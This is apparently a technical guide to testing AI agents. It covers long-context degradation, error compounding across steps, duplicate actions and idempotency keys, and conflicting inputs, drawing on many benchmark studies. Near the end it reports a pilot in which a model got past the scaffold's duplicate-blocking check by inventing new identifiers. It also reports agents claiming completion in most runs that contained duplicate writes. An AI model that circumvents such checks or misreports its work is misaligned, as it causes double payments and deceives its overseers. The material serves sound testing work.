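|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School math | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Larger models' scores fell less. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task and none on the task of adding variables. The published results for a Claude model are identical on two unrelated tasks, probably because of a copying error, so they aren't reliable for comparison. All of these models are now old.

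### Whether spaces and masking isolate length

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes this interpretation. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, found the code in at least 96% of cases at every length from 8,000 tokens up. When Liu masked the same filler at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

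Masking should be harmless if the filler has no effect when visible. Liu attributes the harm to the long gap that masking leaves in the tokens' position numbers, a kind of gap the model never encountered in training. Masking may therefore measure the effect of unfamiliar input as well as length.

Padding with spaces has a similar problem. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0% with the same amount of spaces. A tester who wants to measure the effect of length should use ordinary text unrelated to the task.

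These results weaken the evidence from the two tests that best isolate length, but they don't show that length is harmless. Looking up a code takes no reasoning, and Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens on the multiple-choice questions. The results also don't refute the losses Du and colleagues found with ordinary essays, though either distraction or length could have caused those.

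### How similar text competes for attention

Liu's own explanation for long-context failures is competition for attention. A model weighs earlier tokens with the same softmax function that it uses to choose the next one. If the evidence has a score s and every other token j has a score sⱼ, the evidence receives this share of the attention:

a = exp(s) ÷ (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

If the evidence has a score of 10 and a thousand unrelated tokens each have a score of 0, the evidence receives 96% of the attention. Adding a single competitor with a score of 10 cuts its share to 49%. With a million unrelated tokens and no competitor, its share would be about 2%, so even under this formula, enough added length can draw most of the attention away from the evidence.

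In Liu's 126,473 trials on five small models, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much support the correct answer lost. Input length explained at most 8%. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so these results are correlational.

Accuracy depended heavily on what the competing statements said. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, it stayed between 97% and 100% when they gave codes for different nouns, but was 25% to 52% when at least one gave a different code for the river. Nothing in the input shows which code is right, so any reader would have to guess. The result is a good reason to resolve contradictions before they reach an agent, but weaker evidence that similar text overwhelms a model's attention.

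Distraction can also occur without a contradiction or a long input. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put single sentences before the prompt "The capital of Germany is". "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered one model's raw score for "Berlin" by 2.3, while "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8. They traced part of the interference to a few attention heads, the components of a model that move information between tokens. When they stopped about ten of these heads, 1% of the total, from reading the added text, the models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks. The main analysis used open models of at most 8 billion parameters without chat training, so current agents may be less easily distracted.

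Filler of the same length can have different effects, as Hadeliya and colleagues found with GPT-4.1-nano. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that when questions about Korean spelling were padded to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, English text hurt some models much more than other filler did.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

A longer task can fail more often even if the model is just as accurate at every step. If an agent has to complete H steps, and each one succeeds with probability r, then

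success = r^H

This assumes that r stays the same throughout, that the steps are independent and that one error ruins the task. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

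H = ln(s) ÷ ln(r)

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds half the time on tasks of 69 steps, and raising its reliability to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. A gain that looks negligible on a short benchmark can therefore let the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether r stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy on individual steps fell as the turns went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

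The decline could come from the growing context or from the model's own earlier errors. To separate the two, the researchers replaced all of a model's earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that the longer context contributes to the decline. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

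Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh instead of continuing the pattern. Modern agents mostly use such models, so their own past errors may affect them less. An agent can still be misled by a wrong record it wrote to the database earlier.

### More items or longer items

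In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) separated the effect of more work from the effect of more text. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items at a time, such as movie reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model had classified correctly when given one at a time. Success rates still declined noticeably above 200 items and fell below 20% for every model at 2,000.

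The researchers then lengthened each item from an average of 136 tokens to 326 by adding repeated sentences about grass and sky. This made little difference to success when the number of items stayed the same. Across all the tests, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. Among inputs with the same number of items, the correlation with length was not significantly different from zero.

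This is good evidence that adding work can matter more than adding text, but the filler was unusually easy to ignore because it repeated the same sentences and had labels at each end marking it as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues did not test extremely long inputs, and they acknowledge that length might matter more there.

The items also don't depend on each other, so the study doesn't directly test long chains of steps. But an exact total usually requires every item to be right, so the chance of a wrong result grows with the number of items, as it does with the number of steps in a chain. A model that classifies 99.9% of reviews correctly would get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time. Some of the collapse would therefore occur even if the model handled the thousandth review as well as the first.

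### Nine models under three context regimes

Mittal argues that agents decline because of the number of steps, not the context length. The study analyzed 10,664 trajectories from nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In three of the four kinds of task, the agent received a series of operations, such as updates to account balances or edits to a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link.

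For the first three kinds, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways, or regimes, with 2 to 32 operations. The last column shows how the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, changed each time the number of operations doubled.

| Regime | What the agent received | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
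| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 |
| Padded | All the operations in a single message | −0.40 |

An agent with 80% success would fall to 72% after one doubling in the natural regime and to 67% in the compressed regime. The padded regime, which adds no filler despite its name, tests whether spreading the work over several turns causes the decline. It appears not to, since the slope in the padded regime did not differ significantly from the slope in the natural regime, although success in the padded regime was lower from the start.

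Mittal takes the compressed result as evidence that length doesn't cause the decline, because the decline was steeper with a shorter context. But compression removed information as well as tokens. If the carried-over state omitted something the agent needed, success would fall even if a shorter context otherwise helped. The full history was probably short too, since it held at most 32 brief operations, so the experiment can't show what effect 100,000 tokens would have. A direct test would keep the operations and history the same and insert unrelated text between the operations.

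### Checking the formula against the results

Mittal reports that the formula r^H fitted 28 of 36 combinations of model and task better than a straight line or a sudden threshold did. However, several of the study's numbers fit the formula poorly.

The largest discrepancy is in Mittal's projections. The paper gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, or 2%. Per-step reliability would have to be about 0.90 to give 42% over eight steps and about 0.99 to give the projected 24% over a hundred steps, so no single value produces both figures.

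One possible explanation is that Mittal applied the formula to each model and task separately and then averaged the results. A few nearly perfectly reliable model-task pairs would keep that average high over a hundred steps, for the same reason that pass^k exceeds the average success rate raised to the power k. If so, the projections average very reliable and very unreliable agents, and few individual agents would match them.

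The tool-use results don't fit well either. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models had perfect or near-perfect success with two steps, but the published scores show seven at 100%, one at 20% and one at zero. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 100% at two steps to 7% at four, then rose to 33% at sixteen, which no constant r can produce. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% at eight steps to 13% at sixteen, where the formula predicts 76% (0.87²).

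Across long trajectories, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The formula is still useful as a baseline because it gives the decline to expect if every step is equally reliable. A steeper drop suggests that later steps are harder, or that earlier errors or a growing context are making them less reliable.

### Tests that vary length and steps separately

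Newer studies have found effects of both. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked whether a statement follows from a set of logical rules. In their original test, longer proofs came with longer inputs, so they built a second version in which questions of every depth used the same input. Four open models averaged:

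| Depth of proof | Original input | Shared input of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% (133 tokens) | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% (351 tokens) | 77.3% |
| 10 | 69.8% (2,543 tokens) | 68.3% |

At depth 0, where no chain of rules is needed, the longer input lowered the score by about 14 points. With the input held constant, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered the score by about 17 points. The researchers describe the two effects as comparable. However, the extra text was other rules and facts in the same format, so the 14-point drop may reflect distraction more than length.

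*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models on 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Within a task, an increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of document length was associated with a 1.7-point drop in score. The same increase in the number of dependent reasoning steps was associated with a 1.6-point drop, and in the share of the document needed for the answer, a 2.1-point drop. Length mattered more when the evidence was scattered. These are associations across different questions, and a language model estimated the number of steps, but they suggest that length is one modest factor among several.

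*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current agents. Each agent received a working web application and a copy with features removed, and had to restore the missing features. The tasks required between one and eight repairs that built on each other, such as creating a board before editing a card on it. The average success rate across nine agents fell from 83.4% with one repair to 23.1% with eight. GPT-6 Astra's fell from 100% to 64%, and Claude Opus 5's from 96% to 32%.

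Prompts grew too, from a median of 47,500 tokens per step to 107,500. But success still fell from 82.6% to 24.2% among runs whose prompts averaged 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, so longer contexts can't explain most of the decline. The agents may not have increased their effort enough, since they inspected the applications about 61 times for a single repair but only 15 times per repair when there were eight.

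The nine-agent average happens to match the formula almost exactly, because 0.834⁸ is 23.4%, but the strongest agents do not. With a 96% success rate per repair, Claude Opus 5 should have completed 72% of the eight-repair tasks, more than twice its actual rate. Repairs apparently became less reliable when the agent had to combine them.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they tested. Neutral filler did little harm when the model only had to look up a code or classify short items. Performance fell more when small models had to reason, when the extra text resembled the evidence, or when an agent had to complete many dependent steps. Padding can also do more harm as the number of steps grows. If it lowers an agent's reliability per step from 99% to 98%, the success rate falls by 1 percentage point on a one-step task, but from 61% to 36% on a fifty-step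 task. A tester can check for this by running short and long versions of the hotel task, each with and without 100,000 tokens of unrelated text.

### Shortening, summarizing and restating

Du and colleagues' results most directly suggest restating the relevant facts before answering. They had the model copy out the evidence, then started a new request that contained only that copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, Mistral's score on school math rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The score also rose without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so shortening the input wasn't the only benefit. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on an established long-context test. For the hotel agent, the scaffold could put the booking reference, the request and the unfinished steps into a fresh prompt. The method fails if the copy leaves something out or comes from the wrong record.

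Removing text the agent doesn't need saves money but may not raise its success rate. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) changed a coding agent's scaffold to keep only the current version of each file in the context. Input fell by 9% to 50%, while success rates stayed about the same.

Cutting older text indiscriminately is riskier. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) reports one experiment in which a coding agent had a limit of 32,000 tokens. The agent solved 26 of 199 tasks when the scaffold deleted older tool results, 31 when its history was unaltered and it was stopped at the limit, and 42 when it kept its history in compressed form. This fits Mittal's finding that a restricted history made the decline steeper.

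*T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a wrong length setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already done, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A tester should therefore check that summaries preserve completed actions, identifiers and outstanding instructions, and count repeated tool calls after each summary.

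None of these methods addresses errors that come from the number of steps. To reduce those, the scaffold can combine several operations into one tool, split a large batch into smaller ones or check the records after each change. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a perfect check with one independent retry of each failed step raises that to 99.99%, and raises success over a hundred steps from 37% to 99%. The actual gain would be smaller, because real checks miss some errors and an agent may repeat the same mistake.

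## Duplicate records and repeated requests

Retrying a step helps only if the first attempt failed. If the first attempt succeeded but the reply was lost, the retry repeats the action, and a customer may receive two refunds. Duplicates can also come from outside the agent, such as when a database lists a booking twice, a search returns the same document twice or a customer sends the same message twice.

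### Duplicates and genuine second orders

| What repeats | Correct result | What would make it genuinely new |
|---|---|---|
| A record appears twice in the data | The agent counts it once and acts on it once | The two records have different identifiers |
| A search returns the same document twice | The same answer as with one copy | The texts differ, for example because one is a newer version |
| A customer sends the same request twice | The agent carries it out once and confirms that it is done | The customer wants another one |
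| The agent retries a tool call that timed out after taking effect | One effect in the records | Nothing, because a retry always belongs to the original request |

Two records or requests can have the same content without being duplicates. Suppose a customer books a room and then writes, "One more room for the same dates, please." The second booking call has the same arguments as the first, but the company should end up with two bookings. If the customer had instead resent the original message after getting no reply, there should be only one. If the agent can't tell which the customer means, it should ask before booking a second room.

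### Idempotent operations and request identifiers

An idempotent operation leaves the system in the same state whether it runs once or several times. Setting a ticket's status to "solved" is idempotent, but paying out $50 is not.

A tool can make a payment request safe to repeat with a request identifier, usually called an idempotency key. The scaffold or the agent creates a new key for each intended action and sends it with every attempt at that action. The tool stores the key with the result and, if the same key arrives again, returns the stored result without paying again. An intended second payment gets a new key, so it goes through even if every other detail is the same.

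Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend equivalents for other systems: a self-assigned message ID for email and a hidden marker in the text of a pull request (a proposed code change). They warn against matching by title, because unrelated items can share one.

### A refund that times out after taking effect

Suppose the travel company owes a customer $50 for a broken shower, and the refund tool accepts no keys.

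1. The agent calls the refund tool with the booking reference and the amount.
2. The payment service records the refund, but its reply never reaches the scaffold.
3. The scaffold reports a timeout to the agent. The message is the same as if the request had never arrived.
4. An agent that retries blindly calls the tool again and receives a success message. It tells the customer that $50 is on its way, but the company has paid $100.
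5. An agent that checks first lists the refunds on the booking, finds the $50 and stops.

Checking first works here because the refund is already visible. An empty list would be harder to interpret, since the first call might still be in progress. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's decision against every situation that fits what it has seen. Applied to the refund, their method gives these numbers of payments:

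| Agent's decision after an empty list | First call never ran | First call still in progress | Refund made but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Report the outcome as unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry without a valid key can therefore succeed by luck, but Liu and colleagues still count it as unjustified unless the agent has proof that the first call ended without taking effect.

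The end-state check for the refund has two conditions:

number of refunds on the booking = 1

total refunded = $50

A test that only checks whether a refund exists would pass a run that issued the refund twice. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that τ²-bench's scorer accepts a duplicated refund. The test should count refunds in a log of completed operations, because an agent might reverse the extra one. The final balance would then be correct, even though the customer had seen two payments.

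Checking the records can reveal repeated actions that other checks miss. In a case from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a $15.50 checkout correctly. The simulated user then pressed for timestamps and other details that the tools had not returned. The agent ran the whole checkout again, which awarded the 155 loyalty points twice. The run passed the checks on its actions, their order and its replies, and failed only the check on the records.

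### Double actions, missed actions and wrong totals

Let n be the number of times an action should take effect in a run and x the number of times it does.

- The **double-action rate** is the share of runs in which x is greater than n.
- The **missed-action rate** is the share of runs with a genuine second request (n = 2) in which the agent acts only once (x = 1).

The tester needs both measures because an agent that never repeats a call would have a double-action rate of zero but would fail to place a second order when the user wanted one. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of measures, although its missing-effect rate covers any required action that never happens.

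Runs with an unknown outcome need a separate count. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model responses through several versions of a scaffold and made it crash at chosen points. The version with every protection produced no repeated actions in 200 crashes and replays, while each simpler version produced 117. When Xu disabled the step that looks up what happened after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes stayed ambiguous. If those actions were payments, a company would not know who had been paid.

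Duplicate rows can also distort a total, even when the agent takes no action. Suppose a lookup returns four rows: payment P1 for $120, P2 for $80, P2 again for $80 and P3 for $80. The correct total is $280. An agent that adds every row gets $360, and one that treats equal amounts as duplicates gets $200. These errors of +$80 and −$80 average to zero, so a tester should report the share of wrong totals and count overstatements and understatements separately.

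### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with nine models and 25,930 runs on simulated services for payments, email, tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. Li based every score on a log of completed operations. The table shows how often an agent's action took effect too many times.

| Fault | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
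|---|---|---|---|
| The action took effect but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the call | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the call twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked the records after a timeout. This prevented duplicates when only the reply was missing. It failed when the first call was still in progress, because the agent found no record and retried. When the network delivered a call twice, the agent saw no sign of a problem.

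These rates may be lower than a company would see, because every task ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. In a comparison on six models, removing that instruction raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on calls still in progress. The agents' own reports were little help in detecting duplicates, since 90% of runs with a duplicate ended with a claim that the task was complete.

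UndoBench reports much higher duplicate rates when replies are lost. Under a fixed policy of repeating any failed call up to three times, 53% of runs with two small Llama models produced duplicates, as did 66% of runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Li's test, where the model decided whether to retry, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in only 14% of runs with faults that a lookup could resolve. The tasks also differed, but the retry policy probably explains much of the gap. Li also found that automatic retries below the model cut the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

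Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a scaffold that checks the records before any retry. At the highest fault level, it cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on a customer-activation task and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task. The comparison favors the method, because the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking. The study covered only one model and two tasks, with 25 runs in each condition. The most useful result for testers may be that the baseline agent passed 96% of the invoice runs at that fault level, even though most of them contained a duplicate write.

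All of these studies injected the faults, whereas Trofimov and Novikov looked for natural ones in recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to control simulated apps. Sometimes a block of code adds an item to a cart and then crashes on a later line, so the agent rewrites the block and runs it again. The recovery left lasting harm in 30 of the 143 cases they could confirm and judge. After weighting the sample to match the full set of runs, they estimated a rate of 24.6%, with a wide 95% interval of 16% to 34%. Most of the models were old. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. A monitor for repeated calls would miss the others, which deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

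There is much less evidence on missed actions. The tasks in Li's study and in RetryBench call for each action exactly once, so they can't show how often an agent suppresses a genuine second order. The best available evidence comes from Trofimov and Novikov, who calculated what would have happened if the scaffold had suppressed every call that matched an earlier successful one. It would have stopped all the harmful writes in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. But it would also have suppressed required writes in 30 runs. In one, an agent had emptied the cart after a rejected order and needed to add the same product again.

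### Repeated lookups and repeated text

Agents also repeat calls that change nothing. In *MEMTRACK* (2025), about 20% of tool calls were redundant, and one GPT-5 agent opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) used a language model to judge which calls a small agent could have skipped on GAIA, and it judged 61% of them skippable. These repeats waste time and money but leave the records intact, so a test should count them separately from double actions.

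CARE-PO treats two calls as near-duplicates if they use the same tool, their arguments have a Jaccard similarity (shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens) of at least 0.8, and their results have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.9. Comparing only the tool's name would be too crude because, as *EmailBench* (2026) points out, repeated calls may be fetching the next page of results or looking up different customers.

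Repeating text in the prompt can improve a model's answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared giving a prompt once with giving it twice, and the repeated version did better in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and worse in none. On a task called NameIndex, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. A likely reason is that models process text from left to right, so they can use the later words to interpret the early ones only when the early ones appear again in the second copy.

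Repeating the question appears to help less when a model reasons before answering. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repetition raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy by 3.09 percentage points when it had to answer directly, but by 0.67 points with its default prompts.

Both experiments repeated the question rather than retrieving one document twice among several others. A second copy of a document adds no evidence, but several copies of a claim may still outweigh a source that contradicts it. A tester can check for this by comparing three inputs: one copy of the document, two copies, and one copy plus unrelated text of the same length. The third input separates the effect of repetition from that of a longer context.

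### Protection in the tool, the scaffold or the agent

Li's results and UndoBench's both favor putting the main protection in the tool. In Li's tests, when every tool accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs without special prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, when only some tools supported keys, two commercial models recovered from 33% of the lost replies on tasks they could otherwise complete. When every tool supported keys, the models recovered from 97% and produced no duplicates.

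Checking whether a call took effect cannot replace a key if the call may stay in progress indefinitely. Li's proof compares a first call that never runs with one that takes effect only after the agent retries. In the first case, the agent must eventually retry to finish the task. Lookups before the retry return the same results in both cases, so the agent also retries in the second case and pays twice.

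Waiting works if the delay has a known limit. When calls took 90 seconds, a scaffold that waited two minutes before checking got every action right in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Having the scaffold attach keys raised this to 94%, in 1.5 minutes. Protection against duplicates matters more when many agents run at once, because heavy load can cause timeouts.

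A key prevents duplicates only if the retry reuses it. In Li's study, 432 retries of calls still in progress reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. Models do not always reuse the key. In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also listed an invalid key labeled "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt labeled the same invalid key "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, an older open model often created a new key for the same operation, and keys did not measurably reduce harm.

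The scaffold is therefore a better place than the model to create and store keys, but it can't always tell a retry from a new order. Oracle's documentation for its agent framework describes a flight-booking tool that takes effect once per run, however often the model calls it. The tool's only inputs are the flight and the customer, so a customer who wanted two seats could end up with one. The model should decide whether the customer wants a new order, because only it can interpret the conversation. The scaffold should then assign one key to each new order, and the tool should act only once per key.

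### Testing a tool that already rejects duplicates

If the refund tool blocks repeats, the double-action rate will be zero even for an agent that retries blindly. This shows that the system as a whole prevents double refunds, but not whether the agent avoids requesting them. The tester should also count blocked attempts. If the agent may later work with tools that don't block repeats, the tester should rerun the test with the protection switched off.

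When a request is rejected because a refund already exists, the work is usually done, so the agent should confirm the amount and tell the customer. It should not report a failure or look for a way around the block. In the pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, the scaffold flagged a conflict on three repeats of completed work, and the model got past all three by inventing a new identifier. Preventing duplicates also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. In an UndoBench task that changes a database's structure, the database blocked the repeated change, so blind retrying caused no duplicates, but the agents completed only 52% of the runs that they could complete without the fault.

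The last case to include is a genuine second refund, such as another $50 for a separate problem on the same booking. The test passes if the records show two refunds with different keys, totaling $100.

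## Conflicting inputs

Conflicting inputs cannot both be true, or cannot both be obeyed. They are harder to handle than duplicates, where the agent can ignore one copy. If a booking record shows a two-night stay and the confirmation email shows three, the agent must resolve the discrepancy before it refunds the stay, or report it to someone.

### Kinds of conflict

| Conflict between | Hotel example | Correct result |
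|---|---|---|
| Two sources | The booking record shows two nights and the confirmation email shows three | Use the record if company policy makes it the authority; otherwise ask the hotel |
| A source and what the model learned in training | The hotel's current page gives check-in as 4 p.m., but the model learned 3 p.m. | Use the current page |
| Two instructions | The company tells the agent to pay refunds under $50 at once, and to get approval for every refund | Pay nothing yet and ask the company which rule applies |
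| An instruction and a tool result | The customer asks the agent to cancel "my booking", but the lookup returns two | Ask which one |
| An earlier statement and a later correction | The customer asks for a room near the elevator, then writes, "Sorry, I meant far from it" | Follow the correction |

Contradictory instructions can go unnoticed in a product for a long time. *Arbiter* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could receive instructions to always use a certain planning tool and to never use it. The agent follows one of them, so nothing visibly breaks and nobody fixes the contradiction.

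Some conflicts appear only after the agent has looked something up. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), a study of agents that use graphical interfaces, separates instructions that contradict themselves from instructions that contradict what is on the screen. "Click on the circular button that is shaped like a square" is impossible on any screen. "Select the item priced under $500" seems reasonable until the agent sees that the only item costs $842.03. A test should therefore not require the agent to object before it can check the screen.

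Sources can also differ without conflicting. If one page lists parking at the hotel and another lists a pool, both can be true. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats such complementary information as a separate category, alongside no conflict, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation.

### Which response is right

If a stated priority rule covers a conflict, the agent should apply the rule and often doesn't need to mention the conflict. For example, the company might tell the agent that the booking system outranks emails, or that its refund policy outranks a customer's request.

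Without a rule, the agent can sometimes choose the newer source. This works only for facts that change, such as a room's price, and only if the date shows when somebody last checked the fact. A page that an employee saved again yesterday may still contain last year's price. The agent can also choose a source that it has reason to think is more reliable. For example, the payment service's log is better evidence of a refund than an email promising one.

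If the customer only wants information, the agent can report both values and where each came from. A refund or cancellation requires a single value, so the agent has to ask someone who can supply it. The agent should decline to act if nobody can confirm the value and a mistake would be hard to undo, as with canceling a non-refundable booking.

Models often judge badly when to refuse to answer. Mishra and colleagues gave four open models 736 questions with retrieved documents. For some questions, the documents could not support any answer. They scored refusals with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of refusals that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. No model scored above 0.43. After the models were trained to judge each document and name the type of conflict before answering, all four scored at least 0.83.

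### Fixing the correct response before the run

When inputs conflict, a grader could pass either response unless the tester has written down the correct one beforehand. If the agent refunds two nights, the grader can point to the booking record, and if it refunds three, to the email.

The agent must also be able to work out that response from what it can see. If only the tester knows that the email is right, the score measures which source the agent favors. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) measures this preference in 52 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to deploy an application, but the agent's saved memory and written procedure give contradictory instructions. Nothing indicates which instruction takes priority, so the benchmark records which destination the agent's tool call used. These results are useful for predicting behavior but are not a success rate.

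When no rule, date or further lookup can resolve a conflict, the agent should usually leave the records unchanged and ask the right person. The test should pair these cases with resolvable ones, so that an agent can't score well by always asking or always picking a side.

Tests of conflicts between a tool result and a model's training also need both correct and incorrect tool results. *MemToC* (2026) has 542 factual questions with verified answers. It first records what each model answers without a tool, then gives the model either a correct or an incorrect tool result. An agent that always follows the tool would get every question right if the test used only correct results, and every question wrong if it used only incorrect ones.

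Even a carefully chosen expected answer can be open to dispute. In *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user wants an import tariff based on sushi's country of origin and believes that sushi comes from Korea. The expected response is to correct the user, because sushi originated in Japan. But tariffs normally depend on where goods were made, not where the dish was invented. A second person should try to defend the "wrong" answer before a case enters the test.

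### Five measures

The table applies the measures to invented results from 40 unresolvable conflicts, 60 resolvable ones and 100 consistent inputs.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Unresolvable conflicts that the agent mentions | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Correct-resolution rate | Unresolvable conflicts where it asks and changes nothing | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| | Resolvable conflicts where it leaves the right end state | 48 of 60 (80%) |
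| Silent-choice rate | Unresolvable conflicts where it acts on one side without mentioning the other | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| False-alarm rate | Consistent inputs where it reports a conflict or asks a needless question | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Order-change rate | Conflicts where the result changes when the two sources swap places | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The agent mentioned 22 of the unresolvable conflicts but waited for an answer in only 14. In the other eight, it acted without waiting, which neither the detection rate nor the silent-choice rate would show alone. Both rates cover only unresolvable conflicts here because an agent that follows a customer's correction doesn't need to comment on it.

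A low false-alarm rate can still lead to many needless questions if conflicts are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests contain an unresolvable conflict. At the rates in the table, the agent would mention 55 of the 100 real conflicts and raise 594 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its questions would be unnecessary.

The order-change rate needs a baseline too, since an agent's result can change between identical runs. An agent that picks one of two sources at random changes its result in half of all pairs, whatever the order. The tester can measure the baseline by repeating each conflict in the same order, then subtract it from the order-change rate. If results change in 30% of swapped-order pairs and 12% of same-order pairs, the order accounts for about 18 percentage points. The tester should also score each order separately, because an agent that always follows the last source would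 score 50% over a balanced set, the same as one that guesses.

### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how far a written answer ignores disagreement among its sources. Earlier measures of factual accuracy usually count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so they miss a second document that contradicts it. ConflictScore takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims.
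2. The model compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. A program turns the labels into two scores, for which lower is better.

If D⁺ documents support a claim and D⁻ contradict it, the scores are

CS-C = share of claims for which D⁺ and D⁻ are both above zero

CS-R = average over claims of D⁻ ÷ (D⁺ + D⁻)

Suppose an agent describes a hotel using four documents:

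| Claim | Support | Contradict | In conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel has a pool | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Pets are allowed | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Check-in starts at 3 p.m. | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Breakfast is free | 0 | 4 | No | 1.00 |

CS-C is 2/4, or 0.5, and CS-R is 1.75/4, or about 0.44. The claim about breakfast shows why both scores are needed. Every document contradicts it, but it doesn't raise CS-C because the documents agree with each other.

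A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, which rewards careful wording. If the agent wrote that pets are allowed in some rooms but not others, all four documents might support part of the sentence, which would lower CS-C to 0.25.

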